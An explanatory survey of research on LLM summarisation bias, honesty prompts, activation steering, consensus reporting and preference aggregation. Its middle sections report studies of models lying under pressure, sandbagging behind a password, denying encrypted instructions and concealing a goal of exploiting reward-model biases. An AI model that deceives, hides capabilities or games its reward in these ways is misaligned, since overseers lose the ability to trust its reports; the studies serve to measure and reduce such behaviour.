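In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries from 10 models claimed more than their sources, which were mostly abstracts from leading medical and general science journals. They looked for three signs: a claim about a whole category of people or things with no quantity attached, a past result restated in the present tense, and a recommendation. One abstract reported that certain weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its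 summary, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts. The first only asked for a summary. The second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, because an earlier study had found that this phrase improved accuracy. The third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, but the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by about 1.9. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of the summaries from the first prompt overgeneralised, odds 1.9 times as high would mean about 66%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.3, and the result only just met the researchers' threshold for significance.

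Six of the models received all three prompts. The table gives their results on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. Each figure is the percentage of summaries with such a conclusion minus the 20% of abstracts that already had one.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
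| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The overall figure was 1.9, but the models differed widely. The accuracy prompt hardly affected Llama, which overgeneralised most of the time anyway. With the prompt, DeepSeek produced 41 more generalised summaries out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven fewer, a difference small enough that it could be chance. A user therefore can't assume that the prompt will help, or that it will backfire on every model.

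Peters and Chin-Yee suggest "ironic rebound" as a possible explanation. People who try not to think of a pink elephant think of one more often, and mentioning inaccuracy may likewise make inaccuracy more likely in a model. Peters and Chin-Yee stress that nobody has tested this and that analogies with human psychology need care. The account of prompts in the previous section suggests another possibility, also untested. A demand for accuracy may make a model write like a textbook or an encyclopaedia, and so state findings as general truths in the present tense, as those works do.

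The instruction to be accurate may also have missed the problem, because a model might not treat changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an inaccuracy. The change gets no number wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee, however, judged the summaries against the source's wording and did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. This difference would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made the problem worse. It also suggests that the prompt should name the specific fault. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers automatically rewrite users' prompts so that models summarise results in the past tense. They did not test this, but it is much easier to check whether a model has followed that instruction than whether it has been accurate.

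The choice of model and the temperature mattered as well as the wording. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this kind of work. But with the plain request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the medical abstracts by 20 points, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5 at 21. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. No change of wording reduced the odds nearly as much, but most people who use a chatbot through its website or app cannot change the temperature.

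Faithful summaries were possible. Medical experts summarised 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and did not overgeneralise significantly more than the articles themselves. The odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training is partly to blame, because raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable statement to a hedged and precise one. If so, training rewarded the kind of statement that a request for accuracy is meant to prevent. All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

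### Pressure to say what is false

Unlike the prompts discussed so far, those in MASK pressure the model to say something false. In each of the 1,500 examples, stating the truth would get in the way of the model's task, such as writing a press statement for an employer. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction, matters of opinion and prompts that claimed new evidence, since new evidence might change what the model believes rather than pressure it to misstate that belief. People wrote the prompts because models tended to invent names like "ABC Company", which could reveal that the prompt was a test.

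Ren and colleagues then added a message before the original prompt, labelled as coming from the developer, that told the model to respond honestly and truthfully. This improved the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% for Llama-2-13B, two small open models that were already old at the time, but both still lied often.

Some of that improvement may again come from evasive answers, because the score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. This matters in MASK because no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied comparatively rarely, therefore neither lied nor answered honestly in at least a quarter of them.

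Wang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of instructions with other methods, working with Claude models at Anthropic. They used five settings in which a model makes false statements despite evidence that it has the correct information. One consists of examples from MASK. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers neutral multiple-choice questions correctly but gives wrong answers when the user mentions a harmful purpose. The other three use specially trained models: one solves mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contains a password, one follows encrypted instructions and denies any knowledge of them, and one pursues a goal that it conceals.

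Across the five settings, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues then trained them further on examples in which the system prompt encouraged deception but the model answered honestly. In one, the system prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults, and when the user asks whether it has deceptive instructions, it says it does. None of the examples came from the test settings. This training raised average honesty to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, had much less effect, so the improvement was not merely the result of further training weakening the models' ability to lie.

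The prompts that worked were more elaborate than "tell the truth". The one behind the 65% described a mode in which the model produces only completely honest text, and marked both the question and the start of the answer as part of that mode. The best method without extra training was to show the model 128 worked examples first. Two stranger prompts also did surprisingly well. In one, the assistant refuses to answer, and the model then writes the user's next message, guessing the answer. In the other, an author explains how they write an AI assistant's lines. Both get the model to speak as someone other than the assistant, which fits the idea that the assistant is a character and that the dishonesty belongs partly to that character.

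Simply asking a model to be honest could fail completely. In a sample conversation, someone asks the model with the hidden goal whether it has any hidden objectives and adds "Be completely honest." The model replies that it strives for complete honesty but does not reveal the goal. Instructions worked least well in this setting, where prompting alone produced honest answers 10% of the time, compared with 36% for honesty training. In the MASK, harmful-purpose and encrypted-instruction settings, by contrast, training and prompting together raised honesty to nearly 80% or higher.

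These percentages don't measure how honest Claude is in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues picked the settings because the models lie in them, and in the harmful-purpose setting they kept only questions that Claude got wrong under pressure, so its honesty there started at zero. They also acknowledge that some of their training examples resemble MASK. The study is better evidence about which methods work best, and it suggests that training helps more than a prompt, though a good prompt still helps. It is uncertain whether this holds for newer Claude models, since all of these experiments used versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 3.5.

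Prompting can also be used to check a model's earlier answers, with no special wording or training. Wang and colleagues showed a model a transcript of its own conversation and asked whether the assistant had said anything inaccurate. In a randomly chosen pair of one lie and one honest answer, the lie received the higher inaccuracy score about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Honesty training and a prompt raised this to 88%. Quoting the conversation as a document worked better than asking "did you say anything false?" at the end of it. A user can do the same by pasting an answer into a new conversation. The method can expose a statement that contradicts what the model otherwise represents as true, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

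### Sycophancy

Pressure to say something false can also come from the user's views. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes the answer less accurate. Ren and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models changed their answers to suit different audiences. Someone who writes "I'm sure modified foods are dangerous, what does the evidence say?" may get a different answer from someone who asks the question neutrally.

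It is hard to say whether such an answer is a lie, because the user's remark is both a reason to agree and a small piece of evidence, and on some subjects the user knows more than the model. Ren and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by leaving out prompts with new evidence. An instruction such as "don't just agree with me" could make the model contradict users who are right, so a fair test has to include users with correct opinions as well as mistaken ones, and compare the answers with those to a neutral question. Users can often avoid the problem by leaving their opinion out of the prompt.

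The model with the hidden goal in Wang and colleagues' study was deliberately made sycophantic towards an automated judge. Its developers first gave it documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was towards recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it became generally inclined to do whatever it thought reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to admit this, and it made up other reasons for including chocolate. With the best combination of training and prompting, it sometimes listed its biases in detail, including the one about chocolate.

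Such a confession is useful to someone auditing a model, but it doesn't correct the model's behavior. The 10% and 36% measure how often the model admitted to its habits, and a model that admits to adding chocolate may go on adding it. An instruction against flattery may likewise fail to stop it if preference training has rewarded agreement, especially if that training has produced a human simulator.

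### Changing the activations instead of the prompt

Developers with access to a model's internals can also try to make it more honest without an instruction. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running, usually by shifting them in a direction that researchers have found to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

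Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found such a direction from 50 scenarios. In each, a model had made a mistake in its work and the affected user asked about it. The system prompt told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers recorded the activations for both kinds of answer and fitted a classifier that separates them. This gives a direction v, of length one, and a threshold m. For each token with activations h, they calculate how far h extends in the honest direction, ρ = h · v. If ρ is below the threshold, they move the activations to a target value s that is typical of honest answers, and otherwise they leave them alone:

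h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

A second version instead reflects the activations across the threshold, so that ρ becomes 2m − ρ at the standard strength. If m = 0 and s = 3, the first method moves both a strongly dishonest token at −2 and a borderline token at −0.1 to 3. The second moves the strongly dishonest token to 2 and the borderline token only to 0.1.

Steering to a target raised the MASK honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. Herbster and colleagues also report an improvement on a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The same steering direction worked in settings unlike the one it came from. In Among Us, a game in which impostors must deceive the rest of the crew, steering the impostors to a target increased the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95%. This result is impressive as a test of honesty, but it also shows that steering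 would interfere with legitimate tasks that involve pretending.

These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that steering improved honesty less than simple prompting and training did. The results probably differ partly because the two groups found their steering directions differently. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from a single pair of answers, a confession and a denial, using only the last token, and applied it in a middle layer. Herbster and colleagues used 50 pairs, averaged over whole answers, and tried every layer before choosing one about a third of the way through the model. They attribute much of the gap between their results and weaker earlier ones to the quality of the examples and the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues also say that methods that did badly in their study might do better with more development.

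The tests also differed. In most of MASK, the prompt assigns the model a role, which is close to the situation from which Herbster and colleagues extracted their direction, whereas three of Wang and colleagues' five models had learned to lie or hide their abilities in training. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Herbster and colleagues also tried their direction on models trained to hide a behaviour. An AI investigator uncovered the behaviour in about 80 to 90% of cases when it could use the direction, compared with about 40% with an earlier steering tool. But the investigator only had to find the behaviour eventually, which is easier than getting an honest answer to each question.

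The rise from 53.6% to 81.2% also doesn't show that steering is better than a good instruction, since the baseline was the same model without steering. On MASK, Ren and colleagues compared an honesty prompt with a method related to steering, which trains small additions to a model to shift its activations. The prompt did better on Llama-2-7B (12.2% versus 6.6%), while the trained additions did better on Llama-2-13B (13.1% versus 8.8%).

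Steering can also damage a model's other abilities. Pushing every token by the same amount, the simplest method, lowered scores on three general benchmarks. Steering to a target, which gave the largest gain on MASK, also made Llama less capable. The activations for ordinary text often lay near or below the honesty threshold, and the method moved them all the way to the target. Reflection moved borderline tokens only slightly and preserved the model's abilities best. All of these methods require access to the activations, so only developers and people who run an open model can use them. People using a closed model through its website or app can only change the prompt.

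## Asking for the consensus

A request for the consensus is a question about what people believe, so an answer can report the consensus correctly even when the consensus is wrong. In 1950, most geologists rejected the idea that continents drift. If a model trained only on text from before then were asked what most geologists believed, it should answer that they believed continents stay in place. That answer would be accurate, but it could mislead a user who wanted to know whether continents move.

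### What most experts hold

To report what most experts think, a model needs information about who the experts are and how many hold each opinion. Its training text provides this only indirectly, because it consists of what people wrote, and experts seldom write at length about points on which they agree. In an invented example, 970 of 1,000 specialists consider the genetically modified foods on sale safe and 30 do not. If each of the 970 publishes one page saying so and each of the 30 publishes 40 pages of warnings, the training text contains 970 pages calling the foods safe and 1,200 pages warning against them. A model that reproduced those frequencies would warn against the foods 55% of the time, although 97% of the specialists consider them safe.

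Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, object that models produce likely answers from the statistics of text on the internet, and that their fluency makes these look like professional judgement. One of their questions was about whether a gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO would pick up a particular waveform. The answers were bland and mostly described how such detectors work. Some included the claim that the waveform would be undetectable, and others contained bizarre suggestions. Collins and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' lack of the understanding that people gain by working with the experiment. For example, nobody can turn a large interferometer to face another way, which people in the field may find too obvious to write down.

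On a well-known controversy, the model has more information about the consensus, because its training text also contains reviews of the evidence, statements by scientific academies and polls of specialists. A model that relies on these doesn't have to infer agreement from the number of pages that support a view. It is therefore better to ask "What have the main scientific reviews concluded, and when?" than "What is the consensus?"

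*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured how strongly three small open models assert a scientific consensus when the user sounds sceptical. Its 135,000 responses covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. On climate, Llama's score for asserting the consensus was roughly three times as high with sceptical prompts as at baseline, a rise of 0.119. Qwen's score rose by 0.054 and Mistral's by only 0.002. Prompts that expressed concern instead of scepticism hardly changed any model's score.

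Llama and Qwen thus did the opposite of flattering the sceptic. But how much users heard about the consensus still depended on their attitude, so someone who asked Llama neutrally would have learned less about it than a sceptic. Explicitly asking for the expert view might remove the difference, though this comparison does not test that. The models have only seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading systems. The three subjects are also easy in a sense, because each has a strong consensus and a well-catalogued set of myths, and plenty of text says outright that scientists agree.

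The consensus on less famous questions is probably harder for models to report. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult questions with known answers. Even leading models that got more than 60% right gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and a user who asks only one model won't see the difference. More accurate models have less room to differ, since two models that each get 95% right can give different answers on at most 10% of the questions. The benchmarks also test whether a model can give the right answer, which it could do without being able to report how many experts accept that answer.

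A consensus can also change. If a field gave one piece of advice for twenty years and reversed it two years before a model's training ended, then at a constant rate of publication the old advice appears in ten times as much text as the new. A model that can search the web may find the new advice, but it must still distinguish a new consensus from a dissenting opinion. If the answer gives the date of its evidence, the user can check whether the advice has changed since.

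### What most people hold

To report majority opinion, a model needs a reference population and some measurement of what that population thinks. "Most people distrust modified foods" may be true in one country and false in another. If a polling organisation has asked the question, the model may have learned the result, and its answer should say who was asked, when and in what words. But hardly anyone polls a medium-sized city about its car-free streets, so the model has to guess from what people have written. People who write about street closures probably care about them more than most residents do.

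Whether there is a majority also depends on how one groups the options. In Wu and Bodhwani's invented city, 50% of residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. No single option has a majority, but 80% want some expansion, and 50% want either exemptions or no change. Most residents therefore want more car-free streets, but a model that summarises this as "most residents want broad expansion" makes a mistake that few readers would notice.

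An experiment in *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives some evidence of how well a model represents people's opinions without data about them. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only a topic and a word limit, and asked for a set of opinions that proportionally reflected the general population. A second prompt also included comments written by the particular people whom the opinions should represent. The researchers then scored, from 1 to 6, how well the resulting statements suited those people. Across four sets of comments, the average scores ranged from 2.54 to 3.15 without the comments and from 2.75 to 3.10 with them. Scores were higher with the comments on three of the sets, but lower on the fourth, reviews of an obesity drug (2.75 against 3.15).

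This is poor evidence of how well GPT-4o can estimate public opinion. In the original obesity data, more than 70% of reviewers gave the drug 9 or 10 out of 10, but Boehmer and colleagues selected reviews so that every rating was equally common. A model that reproduced the real distribution would have scored lower. GPT-4o also assigned the scores, because the researchers could not ask the reviewers. The experiment does show that pasting a group's own words into the prompt to make up for a lack of data does not reliably produce a representative answer.

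### A statement that a divided group would endorse

Training text cannot supply a statement that nobody has drafted yet. To write one, the model needs the opinions of the group's members, and it can get them only from the members. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system at DeepMind that works as follows:

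1. Four or five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads.
2. A language model reads the question and the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads one person's paragraph and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree. It does this for every person and every candidate.
4. A formula combines the predictions for each candidate into a score for the whole group.
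5. The group sees the candidate with the highest score, and each member rates it from 1 to 7.

The formula is a social welfare function, which economists use to turn the welfare of individuals into one number for a society. If uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i and n is the number of people, then

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average, and as α grows, W approaches the agreement of the least satisfied member. Suppose four people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5, 5 and 5. The first statement has the higher average (5.5 against 5), but the second has the higher minimum (5 against 1). In the experiments, however, the choice of α made no reliable difference to how people rated the results, perhaps because statements that pleased the group on average also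 pleased its dissenters.

The model that writes the candidates was trained on those that people rated highly for quality, and the reward model learned to predict preferences from people's ratings of agreement. A total of 3,211 people in the United Kingdom took part, in 746 groups. The language model was Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters.

Bakker and colleagues also had Chinchilla write statements with only a prompt and no further training. Groups preferred the trained system's statements in more than 70% of comparisons. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not measurably change how much people agreed. Even a trained model with 1.4 billion parameters did better than the prompted model with 70 billion.

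The members of a group began on different sides of about half of the questions. In 40.8% of these cases, the trained system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

The researchers secretly left out one or two members' opinions to test whether the statements suited the particular group or would have pleased anyone. The excluded members agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The system was therefore using the opinions it received. The difference is modest, though, and Bakker and colleagues admit they do not know exactly why people preferred the system's statements. The statements may also have been more sensible or better written in general.

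A sample statement on speed limits from Bakker and colleagues shows what a consensus statement can leave out. One participant wanted lower limits, to reduce pollution and deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. A third was mostly content. The system wrote that limits "are currently appropriate", and called for stricter enforcement near schools and for educating people about fuel and pollution. It omitted the request for at least some lower limits, which two of the three had made, but kept much of their reasoning. The researchers warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous, or use it to justify a decision that the group never endorsed.

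### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) developed the system further into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Like the earlier version, it generates 16 candidates with a trained version of Chinchilla, but its reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner.

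The Schulze method compares every pair of candidates by counting how many people rank one above the other. A candidate that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. The method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. P finishes ahead of Q if the strongest chain from P to Q is stronger than the strongest chain from Q to P. Near-copies of a statement cannot split its vote under this rule, which matters when one model has written all the candidates.

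The simulated election produces several statements, which the group's members then rank in a real vote. Each member privately criticises the winning statement, the system writes revised statements based on the criticisms, and the group votes again. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised winner to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because it came later, after they had put in more effort. In a further experiment, the members of 50 groups ranked both revisions that took account of their criticisms and revisions that did not, and they still preferred those that did.

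Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement the others preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had received training but were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine had a round of criticism. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements got better ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising fairly or including the minority's view.

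A system that looks for broad support could favor the majority's opinions. To check for this, the researchers converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers and measured where each statement lay between the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36.

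*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* also reports that participants often changed their minds and tended to converge on a shared view. In the first set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

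So the machine partly created the consensus it stated. That may be a mediator's job, but it would be worrying if the model's own slant caused the shift. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that groups moved towards the side the statements favoured.

They also prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, and found evidence that the trained Chinchilla did better. Both models are now old, and the Chinchilla that Bakker and colleagues prompted was only a base model, so their 70% probably overstates the gap today. Still, someone who pastes five opinions into a chatbot and asks for a statement that everyone would sign gets only the drafting, while the system in these studies also predicted each person's reaction and chose among 16 drafts. A group can partly make up for this by asking for several drafts and ranking them itself.

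The machine cannot check facts. If five people who distrust genetically modified foods ask it for common ground, it may well write that the foods are dangerous, and all five may endorse the statement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement, and recommend using the machine as part of a larger process. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but the one they ran did not. The researchers add that people may endorse a statement because it seems a fair record of a disagreement, even if it doesn't quite match their own views.

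*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the results as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Participants in the experiments never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues concede that their method may lose the non-verbal cues and personal relationships of a face-to-face meeting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that there has been little empirical work on whether language models do such tasks well, compared with the amount of speculation and the number of demonstrations.

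### Several statements instead of one

On some questions, any statement that everyone can accept has little content. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a method for choosing a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the population and may contradict each other. (Boehmer and colleagues' paper of the same name is a sequel.) With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, so that at least 20 people like it a lot. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, removes them, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

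If the model predicts ratings and generates statements perfectly, the resulting list satisfies a condition that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. A group of at least 20 people is large enough to deserve a statement of its own. The condition rules out any case in which everyone in such a group would rate some statement, on the list or not, at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.

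Real models are imperfect, so the researchers tested GPT-4o on both tasks. Given a person's answers to a survey on abortion, it predicted how that person would rate a new statement with an average error of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Generating the statements was harder. A single prompt that asked for a statement popular with about 20 people worked poorly because the model struggled to find a group who could agree. Once it had such a group, it wrote good statements. Fish and colleagues therefore used a clustering program to form the groups and used the prompt only to write the statements.

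A later revision of their paper reports a trial on abortion policy from August 2024. One hundred US residents wrote down their views, the method produced five statements, and a second hundred people rated them. Of the second group, 84 said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A list that GPT-4o wrote in response to one direct prompt containing all the survey answers did almost as well, satisfying 78 of the same people. The researchers raised both figures by assigning people to statements after seeing the ratings, so as to make the average rating as high as possible.

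Boehmer and colleagues replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that more common opinions get more words. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a list that gives both views equal space is misleading. Their condition would give the majority nine-tenths of the space. This method scored 3.39 to 3.87 on the four sets of comments, compared with 2.75 to 3.10 for the direct prompt that included the same comments. The gap looks more convincing than in the abortion trial, but here GPT-4o produced both the statements and the scores.

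They also worked out how far the model's errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose its predictions of people's ratings can be off by one level, its statements can please their supporters one level less than they should, and it finds only 80% of the available support. The guarantee then covers only groups at least 25% larger than their fair share (1/0.8 = 1.25), and only against statements that are more than three levels too low, which is not much protection on a six-level scale. This is the worst case, but the method did far better in simulations.

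### The vote inside preference training

In all of these systems, somebody chose a rule for combining people's preferences. Preference training also combines preferences, but usually nobody has chosen the rule. Raters compare pairs of answers, a program learns from the comparisons to score each answer, and further training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against all the others.

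The proof is short in outline. The program gives each answer a a score u(a), and predicts that a rater will prefer a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Fitting adjusts the scores until their predictions match the comparisons as closely as possible. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, and neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

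Suppose raters compare three answers to the question about car-free streets. Answer A recommends broad expansion, B recommends expansion with exemptions, and C recommends no change. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's answer.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
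|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

B wins with 1.45, although a majority prefers A to B and also prefers A to C. The Schulze method would choose A. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45. With C included, B gets a full point because every rater prefers it to C. Since the program can give B only one score, that point also raises B against A. The best-fitting scores imply that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. Whoever decides which answers to compare can therefore affect which one wins, even by adding an answer that has no chance of winning.

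The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their rankings. If the 55% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and their favourite would win. Paid raters may not care enough to do this, but a campaign group that sends feedback on political answers might.

One could defend choosing B because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. Whether this is a good defence depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons do not record. Suppose the 55% would rate A, B and C at 7, 6 and 1, and the 45% would rate them at 1, 7 and 6. The average is then 4.30 for A and 6.45 for B. If the 55% would instead rate them at 7, 2 and 1, and the 45% at 5, 7 and 6, the averages are 6.10 for A and 4.25 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the training data would be identical, but B has the highest average rating in the first case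 and A has the highest in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

With only two answers, Borda count is the same as majority rule, and a minority with a lot at stake can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the few who needed the information.

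Someone who types "give the consensus" into a chatbot is thus addressing a model already shaped by its raters' preferences, which were combined under a voting rule that few of them would have heard of. The model can still report a poll or a scientific review in response. If it instead produces whatever sounds like a sensible middle position, the answer may reflect what those raters tended to prefer.

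Developers can reply that some aggregation is unavoidable. If one model serves everyone, it has to behave in one way despite their conflicting preferences, and refusing to take a position is also a choice that some people like and others don't. There is also no perfect rule to replace Borda count. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once, including that an option like C should not affect the order of A and B. The reply is right, but it is a reason to choose a rule deliberately, and most developers who use the standard method have probably not thought of it as a voting rule.

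Alternatively, developers could ask raters for scores instead of comparisons and fit the average score. This takes strength of feeling into account, but it also rewards people who exaggerate. Developers could also change the fitting procedure to follow a different voting rule, an option Siththaranjan and colleagues explore. Or they could avoid settling on one answer, either by producing a list like Fish and colleagues' or by letting users choose a perspective.

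Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which keeps the comparisons but learns a range of scores for each answer. An answer that all raters find acceptable might have the same average score as one that half of them love and half hate, but the second has a much wider range. Developers can then see where raters disagree, even if nobody recorded who the raters were or what standard they applied.

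The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The method had no information about which judgments were which. It attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves in the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained it on the two kinds separately. This drop showed that it had detected the conflict. They then ranked answers by the bottom of their range of scores instead of the average. On prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply, ordinary scoring ranked the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for this cautious version of the new method. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

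The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values. Ranking by the bottom of the range gives the most weight to whoever dislikes an answer most, which makes sense when the objection is that the answer is dangerous. On the question of car-free streets, it would favour an answer nobody strongly dislikes, which could easily be one that avoids the question.

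## Covering the range of reasonable views in one answer

Someone who asks a chatbot to "present all sides" usually wants one answer that contains every reasonable view, which is called Overton pluralism. They rarely want a set of separate statements, like the five that Fish and colleagues' method produced on abortion policy. To measure Overton pluralism, researchers have to list the reasonable views, which is the harder part, and then check the answer for each of them.

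### Coverage as a formula

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, gave the idea a formal definition. For a question x, W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, the Overton window, and M(x) is the set of answers that the response of a model M contains. The response is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). Few responses manage that, so the researchers measure how much of the window a response covers:

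coverage(M, x) = (number of answers in W(x) that the response represents) / (number of answers in W(x))

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over a set of questions. If there are four reasonable views on car-free streets and an answer includes three, its coverage is 0.75.

The coverage score is more lenient than the definition. M(x) = W(x) requires a response to include every reasonable view and no unreasonable ones, but coverage falls only when a reasonable view is missing. For the broken mirror, W(x) contains only the view that you have a broken mirror and nothing else follows. A response that presents this and seven years of bad luck as two schools of thought still has a coverage of 1. Catching this mistake requires also measuring the share of the response's views that are reasonable, which is one half here.

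Presenting a settled question as open is false balance. The more faithfully a model follows an instruction to "give all sides" of a settled question, the less accurate its answer will be. A safer instruction would be "give every reasonable view, and say so if there is only one", though the model must then decide which views are reasonable.

An answer can also create false balance by presenting views out of proportion to their support. If 970 specialists consider a food safe and 30 do not, an answer with one paragraph for each camp covers both views but misleads the reader about how many specialists hold each. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted score, in which each view counts according to the share of people who hold it. Omitting a rare view therefore lowers the score less than omitting a common one, but the score does not measure how much space or credence the answer gives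 to each view it includes.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if it is popular. In practice, Poole-Dayan and colleagues use popularity, since their window consists of the opinions their participants hold. If they had asked whether genetically modified foods are safe, "no" would have been in the window, and an answer that gave only the scientific finding would have lost points for omitting "no". They avoided this problem by choosing questions about values and dropping political questions on which nearly everyone agreed. Their scores therefore don't measure whether a model presents several views only when it should.

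The boundary is hardest to draw where a question mixes facts with values. Suppose someone asks whether the law should require a label on genetically modified foods, and four people answer:

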